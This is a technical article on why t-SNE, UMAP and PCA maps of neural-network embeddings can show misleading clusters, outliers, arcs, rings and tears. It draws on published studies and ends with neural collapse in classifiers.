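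A second theorem shows that nearly identical data can give very different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce from $n$ points at a given perplexity, and any percentage above zero, there are two data sets that produce those maps and whose corresponding squared distances differ by no more than that percentage. Bergam and colleagues illustrated this by changing the squared distances in a regular simplex of 200 points by at most 1%, and different changes gave strikingly different maps. Such small differences matter because t-SNE has to give each point the effective number of neighbours set by the perplexity. Even if a point's nearest 30 points are barely nearer than the rest, t-SNE shrinks the bandwidth until the small differences in distance produce large differences in affinity.

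Both theorems prove what can exist, but they do not establish how often a network's embeddings resemble an impostor. The perturbations in the simplex experiment were also designed to produce a particular result. Random errors of 1% would change the map but would almost never produce a chosen picture. Still, in practice, the distances between high-dimensional embeddings are often nearly equal, so a map of them may depend on small differences whose origin the researcher has not checked.

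Common preprocessing weakens the exact result, but the problem remains. Reducing the data with PCA first discards part of the added constant along with the dropped directions, which changes the affinities. Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from two Gaussians in 100 dimensions, with several levels of PCA. Data sets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

UMAP behaves nearly the same way. It subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour before computing weights, so a constant added to the plain distances cancels exactly, and one added to the squared distances cancels approximately. In the PBMC3k test, UMAP drew much the same clusters for the original and the impostor but put them in different places. Another method is unlikely to solve the problem entirely. Verma reports a further theorem that every method of drawing data in two dimensions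 distorts the local neighbourhoods of almost all data sets. He also calls t-SNE remarkably effective at visualizing cluster structure and, together with UMAP, arguably the best method of its kind.

### The same invariance removes noise

*Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants* (Lee and Verleysen, 2011) identified the cancellation seven years before UMAP appeared and presented it as the reason t-SNE works so well. The argument starts from how distances behave in many dimensions. For points from a round Gaussian in $M$ dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distances divided by their mean is $\sqrt{2/M}$, which is 1 in a plane, 0.32 in 20 dimensions and 0.03 in 2,000. Squared distances in a plane therefore range from almost zero to several times the mean, while in a high-dimensional space they bunch together far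 from zero.

No method can therefore copy the distances into a plane. Subtracting a constant from the high-dimensional squared distances and rescaling the result would make the two distributions much more alike. t-SNE does this implicitly, with a separate rescaling for each point.

Lee and Verleysen tested the explanation by disabling the invariance. They included each point's distance to itself, which is always 0, in the normalization. The added constant doesn't apply to that distance, so the common factor no longer cancels. On 1,000 points from a 30-dimensional Gaussian and on 1,000 MNIST digits, this version of t-SNE preserved fewer of each point's nearest neighbours than the standard one. When they duplicated half of the digit images and added speckle noise, standard t-SNE usually kept the near-duplicates together but did poorly on wider neighbourhoods. Ignoring the nearest neighbour's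 extra closeness restored the quality.

In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes in 2,000 dimensions with centres 10 apart, the invariance cancels the 4,000 that all of a point's squared distances share. This leaves the class difference of 100, on top of random variation of about 110. With 200 points per class and a perplexity of 30, a point gets roughly 87% of its affinity from its own class according to the Gaussian formulas, compared with 50% under random mixing.

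A gap between these classes in the map would exaggerate how clustered the embeddings are, since their silhouette score is close to 0. But it would correctly suggest that the classes are separable, since a linear rule separates them almost perfectly. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance can be useful in this way. They mapped two Gaussians in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions, and the maps looked much the same even as the distances became more uniform. That stability helps someone who wants to know whether a network distinguishes two classes.

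The filter removes only the part of the noise that all the squared distances share. The remaining random variation grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. In 200,000 dimensions, with the centres still 10 apart, a point gets only about 55% of its affinity from its own class by the same calculation, although the best linear rule would be as accurate as before. The invariance also doesn't help when the noise happens to produce a pattern, because t-SNE amplifies accidental differences in distance just as it amplifies meaningful ones.

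Whether a gap is an artifact thus depends partly on what a researcher concludes from it. The gap in this example is clearly false separation if a researcher takes it to show compact clusters. A classifier could tell the two groups apart, but the map alone cannot establish that, because tight clusters and noisy ones can produce the same picture.

### Points that jump across the gap

A second cause is that t-SNE tends to leave few points between two groups on the map, even if the data contain many intermediate points. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) investigated this in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* by working out where one additional point would go. Ordinary t-SNE has no function for placing a new point, because it computes positions only for the points it is given.

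Liu and colleagues therefore defined a leave-one-out map. They keep the positions $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of the other points fixed and look for the best position $y$ of the extra point. If $p_j$ is its affinity with $x_j$, the terms of the t-SNE loss that involve $y$ are

$$L(y) = 2\sum_j p_j \log\left(1 + \|y - y_j\|^2\right) + \log\left(Z + 2\sum_j \frac{1}{1 + \|y - y_j\|^2}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $1/(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)$ over the fixed pairs. The construction assumes that one more point hardly moves the others. That is plausible for an ordinary point in a large data set, although a single point in a specially chosen place can destroy the clusters in a t-SNE map.

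Liu and colleagues then moved a point steadily through the data from one of two overlapping groups to the other. Its position in the map changed little for most of the path, but between 0.47 and 0.48 of the way along, it jumped across the entire gap to the other group.

A simplified calculation shows where the jump comes from. Shrink the two groups in the map to single spots 10 units apart, ignore repulsion, and let the extra point have a share $a$ of its affinity with the left group and $1-a$ with the right. Its position $y$ on the line between them minimizes

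$$a\log(1 + y^2) + (1-a)\log\left(1 + (10-y)^2\right).$$

For $a = 0.5$ the function has two equally deep valleys, at 0.1 and 9.9. The midpoint is the worst position between the two groups, even though the point belongs equally to both. The left valley is deeper when $a$ is slightly above 0.5 and the right one is deeper when $a$ is slightly below, so a tiny change in the affinities moves the best position by almost the full 10 units.

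The Student curve causes this. Under the Gaussian curve of the older SNE, the corresponding function, $a y^2 + (1-a)(10-y)^2$, has a single valley at $y = 10(1-a)$. The point would move smoothly from one group to the other as its affinities changed, and would sit halfway when they were equal. With the Student curve, the pull weakens at long range, so a point close to one group is pulled only weakly toward the other. In the simplified model, the two valleys appear once the groups are more than 2 units apart. Repulsion and the groups' actual shapes change the exact figures in a real map.

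A classifier often gives similar probabilities to two classes for inputs near the boundary between them. These inputs may connect the two classes in the embeddings, but t-SNE can split them between two clearly separated clusters. The map then makes the classifier look confident about every input, even though the embeddings contain a gradual transition.

Other researchers have since measured the same fragility by a different method in *Visualizing stability*, which computes how much each gene influences each cell's position in the map, for 1,000 cells and 100 genes. The positions were most sensitive where two kinds of immune cell, CD4 and CD8 T cells, met. These cells are biologically similar and t-SNE had not separated them clearly, so the map was least stable where the data were ambiguous.

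### Fragments and clumps at low perplexity

The leave-one-out map also has a discontinuity that breaks up groups. At low perplexity, each point has appreciable affinity with only a few others. The loss $L(y)$ can then have many separate local minima, one near each small group of points, and a small change in the data can move a point from one minimum to another. Liu and colleagues found that t-SNE with a low perplexity splits continuous data into spurious fragments in this way.

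In 2016, *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* presented maps of 500 points drawn from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions, which contains no clusters. At perplexity 2, the map showed dramatic clumps. The article warned that someone tuning perplexity to bring out structure might mistake these clumps for a real finding. At perplexity 30, the clumps disappeared and the points spread out evenly. The article considered this map more accurate than any linear projection, because points from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie close to a sphere with roughly equal spaces between them.

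By a standard approximation, the nearest of the other 499 points to a typical point in that sample is about 11.7 away, the tenth nearest is 12.3 away and the average distance is 14.1. At perplexity 2, t-SNE concentrates a point's affinity on a few neighbours that are only a few per cent closer than the next ones, and chance in the sampling determines which points those are. t-SNE pulls these neighbours together and pushes everything else away, producing clumps that look like dozens of small categories.

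Lee and Verleysen tested t-SNE on pure Gaussian noise. They expected a finite sample to have some random structure and gave t-SNE credit for preserving the neighbourhoods in it. By that measure, a clump of accidental neighbours can count as a success because its members are close to one another in the sample. But a new sample from the same distribution would have different clumps, and someone who wants to learn about the network needs structure that would recur with new inputs.

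Raising the perplexity is a good remedy for these fragments. Colours can also help, because accidental clumps will usually contain a mixture of colours if the labels come from outside the map. A single-class clump is harder to judge, since a class that forms a continuous region in the embeddings can also break into fragments, which a reader may take for subclasses. The jump between two overlapping groups is more persistent. In the simplified model, the groups only need to be more than 2 units apart for it to appear, whatever the perplexity.

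### Two scores for unreliable points

Liu and colleagues derived a diagnostic score for each kind of discontinuity. One of these, the perturbation score, measures how far a point moves in the leave-one-out map when its embedding changes slightly. A point deep inside a group hardly moves, while a point close to the switch between two groups may cross the gap. Island membership is therefore least trustworthy for points with high scores.

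The singularity score measures how flat the bottom of a point's valley in $L(y)$ is. It is high when the curvature in the flattest direction is close to zero, because a small change in the affinities can then shift the lowest point a long way. In the simplified model this happens exactly when the two groups are 2 units apart, where the midpoint changes from a valley into a hill. The score is meant for the fragments that arise at low perplexity, so a researcher can compare it across several perplexities and avoid those at which many points score high.

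In the experiment most relevant to neural networks, Liu and colleagues used t-SNE to map embeddings from a ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers. They embedded 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", and 1,000 images of textures. Textures belong to none of these classes, so an accurate map would place them apart from the class groups or at least between them. t-SNE placed many of them inside the groups. Without separate colours, a reader would have mistaken them for members of those classes.

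The perturbation score recovered some of the lost information. Liu and colleagues evaluated it by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen texture image scores higher than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The perturbation score's mean AUROC was 0.75. Of two general methods for detecting unusual data, kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of principal component analysis, reached 0.698. The other, a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the bulk of the data, reached 0.410, worse than guessing.

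An AUROC of 0.75 means that a texture image ranks below a randomly chosen photograph about a quarter of the time. That is good enough to identify points in a group that deserve a second look, but too weak to clean up a map automatically. The margin over kernel PCA is also modest. The method is more convincing because its score comes from the instability of the map itself and requires no labels for the texture images.

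Liu and colleagues also compared their scores with three earlier diagnostics for such maps. EMBEDR and scDEED flag points whose neighbourhoods the map preserves no better than it would for randomized data. DynamicViz draws new maps from resampled data and records how much each point moves. A point can pass a neighbourhood test even if its position is unstable. For example, a point halfway between two groups may land among some of its true neighbours, although a slightly different embedding would have put it on the other side of the gap. A later package, presented in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, flags neighbourhoods whose points the map has scattered over several regions.

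None of this shows how strongly the embeddings cluster. The singularity score depends only on the affinities and the positions in the map, so it is identical for the PBMC3k cells and their impostor. Every point in a map can score well even when all distances in the data are nearly equal.

### Why outliers end up near the groups

The texture images are an example of a more general weakness in how t-SNE treats points far from all others. t-SNE averages the two affinities of each pair, which guarantees that even the most remote point has some influence on the map. That guarantee is a reasonable basis for thinking t-SNE suits outlier detection, but Bergam and colleagues showed that it also prevents the map from showing how far away the outlier is.

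The paper defines an outlier's strength $\alpha$ as the width of the widest empty slab separating it from all the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1 if the diameter is smaller than that). Its theorem states that no stationary t-SNE map, from any data and at any perplexity, contains an outlier with $\alpha$ above 3.266, apart from a small term that vanishes as the number of points grows. The paper's prose gives the limit as roughly 3.6.

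The proof compares the outlier's total affinity in the data with its total in the map. In the data, t-SNE sets a bandwidth wide enough to give even the most remote point neighbours, so the total never falls below $1/(2n)$. The map has no adjustable bandwidth, so affinity there depends on actual distance. If the outlier were at $\alpha = 10$ in the map, its affinities would total at most about $1/(50n)$, a twenty-fifth of the minimum in the data. Attraction would then exceed repulsion, and gradient descent would pull the outlier inward, unable to stop until it was much closer.

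In practice the compression is far stronger than the bound requires. Bergam and colleagues seldom saw an outlier with $\alpha$ above 0.2 in a t-SNE map, and some outliers ended up surrounded by the other points. PCA roughly preserved the outliers' strength, because it is a projection and does not adjust to each point's surroundings.

They also used a data set of card transactions in which 492 of 284,807 are fraudulent. In a sample of 5,050 points with 30 features, including 50 frauds, two PCA axes kept most of the frauds apart from the ordinary transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together. This is evidence that t-SNE lost some of the separation in the data. Each fraud also had an empty slab between itself and the ordinary points, but this is weaker evidence, because a calculation shows that more than 99% of the points in a round Gaussian cloud of 5,000 points in 30 dimensions have such a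 slab.

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) review such uses in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* and observe that both methods separate clusters well but preserve distances poorly. Outliers are defined by distance, so an isolated point in a t-SNE map may be worth checking, but a map without isolated points is only weak evidence that the data has no outliers. UMAP is no safer, since in experiments by Bergam and colleagues it tended to put outliers inside the groups, whereas t-SNE often put them at the edges.

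t-SNE can also hide large numbers of outliers. Bergam and colleagues took embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics from the language model RoBERTa and added 1,100 artificial points, each separated from the articles by 0.8 to 1 times the data's diameter. The topic groups in the t-SNE map looked as good as before, although a third of the points were now artificial. PCA has the opposite weakness. When Bergam and colleagues added 100 outliers to two Gaussian groups, the outliers dominated the PCA map and obscured the groups.

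## Where do arcs, spirals, loops and broken curves in these plots come from?

Maps of embeddings often contain arcs, spirals and loops as well as islands. The projection method or its settings may have produced such a shape. If the shape exists in the embeddings themselves, it may have a trivial cause, such as each point resembling the one before it, or it may reflect something the network has learned, as researchers have argued for the helices that some language models form when they represent numbers. The arc is the best understood of these shapes because PCA, which has no random start or perplexity setting, produces it.

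### Why PCA bends an ordered sequence

Suppose $n$ points have a natural order, such as moments in time, and the similarity between two points falls off smoothly with the number of places between them. PCA can compute its map from the table of inner products between the points, after their mean is subtracted. An eigenvector of this table is a list of numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales. Up to scale, the leading eigenvector gives the points' first coordinates and the next gives their second.

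If the inner product of points $i$ and $j$ depends only on their separation, so that it equals $s(j-i)$, then waves have this property:

$$\sum_j s(j-i)\cos(\omega j+\varphi) = \Big[\sum_m s(m)\cos(\omega m)\Big]\cos(\omega i+\varphi).$$

The sine terms cancel because $s$ is the same in both directions. The bracket is the eigenvalue, which is largest for slow waves. A fast wave changes sign several times within the range over which points are similar, so its terms largely cancel. Points near the two ends of the sequence lack some neighbours, which restricts the waves that fit. In the simplest case, these waves complete a whole number of half-cycles between the first point and the last.

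If $\theta$ runs from 0 to $\pi$ along the sequence, the first two coordinates are proportional to $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the map is the parabola $y = 2x^2 - 1$, apart from the scale of the axes, with the ends of the sequence at its tips and the middle at its lowest point. The second coordinate is a function of the first, so it adds nothing to the order of the points. The curve is therefore not evidence that the data leave one state, pass through a second and come partway back.

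### Horseshoes in the votes of the US House

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, analysed this arc in the 2005 votes of the US House of Representatives. They kept the 401 members who voted on at least 90% of the roll calls and defined the distance $d$ between two members as the share of 669 roll calls on which they disagreed. They applied classical MDS to $1 - e^{-d}$, which leaves short distances almost unchanged and compresses long ones. The resulting three-dimensional plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

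Their model of a single party places the legislators evenly along a left-right line from 0 to 1. Each bill has a random cut-point on the line, with the "yes" votes on one side and the "no" votes on the other. Two legislators disagree when the cut-point falls between them, so the probability of disagreement equals their distance on the line. For a legislator at position $t$, the first two coordinates are approximately proportional to

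$$0.26\,\sin\big(3.67(t - \tfrac12)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.15\,\cos\big(6.39(t - \tfrac12)\big).$$

The sine peaks about 7% of the way in from each end and then falls back slightly, which bends the tips inwards and makes the curve a horseshoe rather than an exact parabola. This is also why the most extreme representatives were not quite at the tips of the real plot.

The order along each horseshoe is meaningful. Diaconis and colleagues compared it with two published ratings of how liberally each member voted, one based on 20 votes and the other on 107, and found them mostly consistent. In one disagreement, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both Republicans, had the same 15% rating on the 20 votes but ranked 248th and 373rd in the MDS order. Each had taken the liberal position on three votes, but they had none of those votes in common.

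The bend, by contrast, has a trivial cause. MDS would have produced a straight line if it had been given the legislators' distances along the line. But the raw data are lists of votes, in which every bill is a separate dimension. From left to right through a party, the vote changes on one bill after another, and each change is a step in a new direction, so the path through the space of votes is never straight. Diaconis and colleagues got a similar picture from PCA on the votes themselves. Psychologists call this the Guttman effect, and ecologists have found horseshoes that follow gradients such as altitude.

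### Random walks, training runs and layers

A path can have the same geometry with no meaningful order beyond the passage of time. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, simulated 1,000 steps of a random walk in 10,000 dimensions. Each step was an independent random draw, and the walk had no preferred direction. They proved that when the walk is long and has many more dimensions than steps, the position at step $t$ on the $k$-th principal component is

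$$\text{constant} \times \frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, and the simulation matched this closely. Any two components therefore trace a Lissajous curve, the figure that results when one wave sets the horizontal position and another the vertical. The first two components give a parabola, and the first and third an S-shaped curve. The second and third give a curve that crosses itself and encloses a loop.

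The first principal component of the random walk holds about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%. The steps contain slow and fast waves in equal measure, but the position is the running total of the steps. Taking a running total divides the height of a wave by its frequency, so a wave with $k$ half-cycles has a variance proportional to $1/k^2$. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the $k$-th component's share of the variance is $6/(\pi^2k^2)$. PCA chooses its directions after the walk has taken place, so it finds whichever directions the walk happened to drift in. A second walk would drift in an unrelated direction, but its map would look the same.

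This pattern has led people to mistake a concentration of variance for evidence of simple data. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, examined maps of the influenza strain H3N2, in which distances reflect how well antibodies against one virus block another. Two-dimensional maps had predicted held-out measurements about as well as maps with more dimensions, which suggests that the virus evolves in a space of few dimensions. They repeated the procedure on simulated data from a random walk in 100 dimensions and again found that using more than two dimensions did not improve predictions.

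Moore and Ahmed also found two ways to tell a random walk from a straight course. One is to compute the principal components from the first half of a path and measure the variance of the second half along them. For a random walk, the first component then largely stops dominating. The other is to plot squared distance against elapsed time. The steps of a random walk in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to one another, so the squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas on a straight course it grows with the square of that number. In the influenza data, squared distance grew in proportion to time, as in a random walk, and they concluded that a walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced the data. The second test can also expose a false loop, because in a real loop the distance from the start must eventually shrink.

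Researchers make similar plots of a network's parameters during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps and applied PCA to its parameters over 1,500 steps from the middle of training. The curves looked almost identical to those of a random walk, so the arc was not evidence that the network was learning, although it did reach 71% accuracy on new images. The differences from a random walk were more informative. The first component held more variance than a random walk would give it, and the ends of the parabola turned slightly outwards, which suggests steady movement in one direction.

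The same caution applies to time series and to plots of a network's layers. Many networks add each layer's output to a running vector, so consecutive layers represent an input by similar vectors. If these additions are nearly perpendicular, the layers form a random walk, which PCA draws as an arc. Even with only 28 points, Moore and Ahmed's formulas give the first two components 61% and 15% of the variance, the same shares as in the limit of a long walk. An arc of layers is therefore weak evidence that the network's computation changes direction halfway through.

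Not every sequence produces an arc. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also simulated walks with a pull towards a central point. The Lissajous curves remained when the pull was too weak to have much effect within 1,000 steps, but became unrecognisable when each step removed a tenth of the distance to the centre. An arc therefore shows that the points change gradually over a period comparable to the one plotted, but not which way they are going or why.

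Genetic variation that changes smoothly over distance produces waves in PCA maps on its own, but population geneticists long interpreted gradients and waves in maps of human genetic variation as traces of particular migrations. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's similar findings in neuroscience, Dyer and Kording (2023) attribute the problem to PCA optimising specific statistical properties of the data, which may not match the most intuitive interpretation of the plot.

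### How t-SNE and UMAP reshape lines and groups

PCA preserves straight lines, so a curve in a PCA map corresponds to a curved path in the embeddings. t-SNE and UMAP can bend a line that was straight. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* maps two parallel lines of 75 points each, with a little noise, and at suitable perplexities both lines curve slightly outwards. The lines bend because t-SNE expands dense regions, and the middle of a line has less empty space around it than the ends. Repulsion between the lines also bends them, since a point in the middle of one line has more points of the other line close by than a point at the end has.

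t-SNE can also draw a ring from data that contain none. In another of the article's examples, two groups of 75 points shared a centre in 50 dimensions, but one was 50 times as spread out as the other. At perplexity 50, the wide group became a circle around the compact one. All the outer points were about equally far from the inner group, and a circle is the planar shape that reproduces this. The positions around the ring have no such justification, because the outer points came from a round Gaussian cloud without any circular order.

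Stopping t-SNE too early produces other shapes. In the article's runs at perplexity 30, two ordinary clusters appeared as thin lines or near-points when t-SNE stopped after 10 to 120 steps, but these shapes were gone once the map was stable.

UMAP makes thin curves even when it runs to completion. Damrich and Hamprecht gave it points from a ring with some width and started it from the correct layout, but UMAP still contracted the ring to a thin circle. Because repulsion is so weak in practice, the effective target similarity is almost 1 between linked points and almost 0 between the others. Linked points therefore move as close together as they can instead of keeping their original spacing, so the ring loses its width. A thin strand in a UMAP map is poor evidence that the embeddings vary along only one dimension.

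Small samples also raise the risk of finding structure in noise. *UMAP* lists this as a weakness of its method and notes that the problem lessens as the sample grows.

### Cut circles and torn sheets

Breaks in a curve can also be artifacts. Li and Mossel drew 1,000 points from a circle in the plane and ran t-SNE with nearly default settings from a random start. The data were already two-dimensional, so a perfect copy was possible, but the final map was an open curve. They note that tuning the settings can easily close the loop.

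The loss does little to prevent such a cut. In a calculation for 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle at perplexity 30, the pairs on opposite sides of any one cut hold only about 0.6% of the total affinity. Once the ends are apart, little pulls them back together. The attraction between two map points at distance $d$ is proportional to $d/(1+d^2)$, which is 25 times weaker at a distance of 50 than at a distance of 1. Other parts of the curve may also block the way.

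t-SNE can draw the same curve as whole in one run and broken in another. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* shows this with a trefoil knot, a closed curve in three dimensions. Of five runs at perplexity 2, two produced an unbroken circle and three produced a broken curve. At perplexity 50, all five runs looked the same. Breaks that appear in only some runs are artifacts of the optimisation, since the data do not change.

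Li and Mossel found that maps of points on a sphere became less faithful as the number of dimensions increased. In three dimensions, the map still showed which points were near one another, though less well than for the circle. In five, points that were far apart on the sphere appeared side by side, and in 20 the map was worse still. Some of this is unavoidable with any method. They proved that if $n$ points lie at random on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ no larger than $2^d$, then in a large sample almost every point ends up very close in the map to some point at least 0.2 away from it on the sphere. This is because, if the map is divided into a grid with far fewer cells than points, most points must share a cell with another point, while no two points on the sphere are likely to be closer than 0.2. For 1,000 points, the condition on $n$ holds in ten or more dimensions.

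In the same paper, Li and Mossel removed a wide band around the middle of the 20-dimensional sphere, leaving two separate caps, and mapped 1,000 points from them. t-SNE correctly drew two islands. But when they coloured the points by a coordinate that varied within each cap, the colours were mixed throughout both islands, so the arrangement inside each island showed almost nothing about the data. An arc or gradient inside an island therefore needs its own evidence, even if the island is genuine.

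t-SNE can tear a sheet just as it can tear a circle. The standard test is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, which a good method should unroll. Im, Verma and Branson (2018), in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding under f-divergences*, found that t-SNE broke it into separate pieces and traced this to the Kullback-Leibler loss. If each pair of points either counts as neighbours or does not, minimising this loss amounts to maximising recall, the share of a point's true neighbours that stay close to it in the map. Minimising the reverse divergence, with $p$ and $q$ exchanged, maximises precision, the share of a point's neighbours in the map that are true neighbours.

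High recall suits clusters, because a cluster looks right as long as its members stay together, in any arrangement. A continuous curve or sheet needs precision, because the order within each small neighbourhood matters. The experimental results broadly fit this pattern. The usual loss did best on handwritten digits of several classes and on gene activity in five kinds of tumour. The reverse divergence did better on images of the digit 1 alone and on 698 rendered faces that varied smoothly in head angle and lighting.

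The argument explains why t-SNE can arrange points poorly inside a group, but it does not fully explain a tear, since a tear separates true neighbours and so lowers recall. The starting layout is part of the cause. In *ActUp* (2023), both t-SNE and UMAP failed to unroll a Swiss roll of 10,000 points when they started from random positions instead of a layout computed from the neighbour graph. The leave-one-out map is another part, since a point on a continuous path can jump from one group to another. In *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024), t-SNE and UMAP also failed to lay out the points of a spiral in order along a line, recovering the order only in pieces at every setting tried.

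Van der Maaten responds to such examples by asking, "who cares about Swiss rolls when you can embed complex real-world data nicely?" In *May the force be with you*, Zhang, Gilbert and Steinerberger (2022) quote him and disagree, arguing that both methods break continuous data into random sub-clusters that the data do not contain. His answer is reasonable for someone who wants to see well-separated classes. But inputs such as the faces vary continuously, so separate islands in a map of their embeddings may be pieces of one continuous group that the method has split.

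### What the starting layout contributes

Much of a map's large-scale shape comes from the starting layout, as the comparison of t-SNE with UMAP showed. Kobak and Linderman stressed in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure* that starting t-SNE from PCA changes neither the algorithm nor its loss.

A random start can split a group as well as misplace it. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, a randomly started UMAP map of blood cells put natural killer cells in separate groups on opposite sides of another cluster, although the groups shared many neighbours. In *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020), UMAP and a related method, TriMap, gave consistently poor maps across random starts, even after tuning, so a shape that appears in every run may still be an artifact.

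An informative start may introduce a shape of its own. Kobak and Berens replied to this objection that a random start is a more serious source of artificial structure because it depends on the seed. That is a good reason to prefer an informative start for clusters, but the objection has some merit for ordered data. If each point's neighbours are the points before and after it, the eigenvectors of the neighbour graph are the same cosines that PCA finds in a random walk. UMAP's default start, a spectral layout built from these eigenvectors, is then an arc, and so is a PCA start for t-SNE. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* gives a reason to expect the arc to survive, since the start is already close to the best layout for a simplified version of UMAP's loss. An arc in a PCA map and an arc in a UMAP map may therefore have the same cause.

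### A ring of fossil teeth and a swirl of word pairs

The distance measure chosen before running t-SNE can determine whether a shape appears. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, mapped 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal, each described by nine measurements. t-SNE produced a ring at every perplexity from 12 upwards with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, but no ring with Euclidean distance. Marchetti argues that the ring is real and that measurement noise hides it when Euclidean distance is used. As support, he cites persistent homology, a method that links points at ever larger distances and records how long each loop lasts. There was one dominant loop with cosine distance and several weaker ones with Euclidean distance.

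A simpler explanation is that the ring comes from using cosine distance, which ignores the length of a vector. The first two principal components hold about 94% of the variance in these data, so the points lie close to a plane through their centre. Without its length, a vector in a plane has only an angle, and angles form a circle, so a shapeless oval cloud would also become a ring. The persistent homology result doesn't rule this out, because its clearest loop also depends on cosine distance. Marchetti's comparison with points drawn from a circle doesn't rule it out either, because the cosine distances in an oval cloud would also pile up at the two extremes. A hollow centre in the Euclidean data would be much stronger evidence of a real loop. The same concern applies to embeddings, which researchers often compare by cosine distance, whenever two directions carry most of the variance.

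The best-documented spiral in word embeddings is harder to explain. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) took pairs of antonyms and synonyms, subtracted one word's embedding from the other's, and mapped the difference vectors with UMAP. It did the same for control pairs made by shuffling the words within each list. The map was a swirl in which each of the four sets formed a thin strand. The swirl appeared at many UMAP settings and with embeddings from five models, from the older word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, to two recent OpenAI models.

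The swirl disappeared when Luisto used cosine distance, or joined the two embeddings end to end instead of subtracting them. PCA and t-SNE did not show it either, although they showed other unusual shapes for the largest OpenAI model. Without the shuffled pairs, the plot became more diffuse for most models. Luisto has no explanation but argues that a shape so stable across settings and models is not an artifact. Stability rules out an accident of one run or one parameter choice, but it is weaker evidence against an artifact that UMAP produces systematically, such as the contraction of a ring to a thin circle.

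Luisto also trained classifiers to tell antonyms from synonyms. On word2vec differences, with no word shared between the training and test pairs, a small neural network was 65% accurate on the original vectors and 91% accurate on the UMAP map. This suggests that the map captures something real about the pairs, but it may place a test pair according to which list its words came from rather than how the two words are related. That is possible because the shuffled antonyms consist of words from the antonym list, and the procedure creates them from the test pairs as well as the training pairs.

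The swirl disappears under cosine distance, which suggests that the length of the difference vectors is part of the cause. Antonyms and synonyms have more similar embeddings than shuffled pairs do, so their difference vectors tend to be shorter. The swirl might then mostly arrange pairs by length, which would make it a real shape with a trivial cause, perhaps thinned by UMAP's contraction. This alone would not explain why t-SNE showed no swirl with the same vectors. Colouring the points by the length of the difference vector would test the idea, and running UMAP from a random start would show how much of the swirl comes from the spectral layout.

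## How much of the geometry comes from the network's training?

Even a shape that is present in the embeddings can reveal little about the inputs, because training itself pushes embeddings into particular arrangements. This is clearest in classifiers, where training moves the embeddings of each class towards a single point. A t-SNE map of the training inputs can therefore show a separate cluster for every class even if the classes are meaningless.

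### Neural collapse

Researchers usually train classifiers with the cross-entropy loss. The last layer turns an embedding into one score $z_i$ for each of $K$ classes, and the loss for an input of class $k$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}.$$

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class, so it never quite reaches zero. If there are ten classes and the correct class scores 5 higher than each of the others, the network classifies the input correctly and the loss is 0.059. If the gap grows to 10, the loss falls to 0.0004. Training therefore keeps moving the embeddings long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training inputs.

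Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase by training 480 image classifiers from three families on seven data sets and keeping the most accurate one for each combination. In the last layer before the scores, the embeddings of the training images in each class converged on their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles between each pair. The weights of the final linear classifier lined up with the class means, and its decisions came to match a rule that picks the nearest class mean. They called this pattern neural collapse.

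Equal lengths and equal angles are enough to fix the size of the angle. Let $u_1, \dots, u_K$ be the centred class means, scaled to length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine between any two of them. If the classes are equally large, the centred means sum to zero, so

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k u_k\Big\|^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With two classes, the class means end up on opposite sides of their common centre. With three they are 120° apart around it, and with ten they are about 96° apart. The class means are all equally far from each other, so the mean for cats is as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks.

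Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, explained the pattern without modelling most of the network. They let each training input have any embedding and minimised the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on large embeddings and weights. With equally large classes and at least as many dimensions as classes, every best solution is fully collapsed. With more dimensions than classes, there are no other local minima for gradient descent to get stuck in. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, extended the result to complete ResNets and transformers. The best solutions for these networks are approximately collapsed, and more closely so as the networks get deeper.

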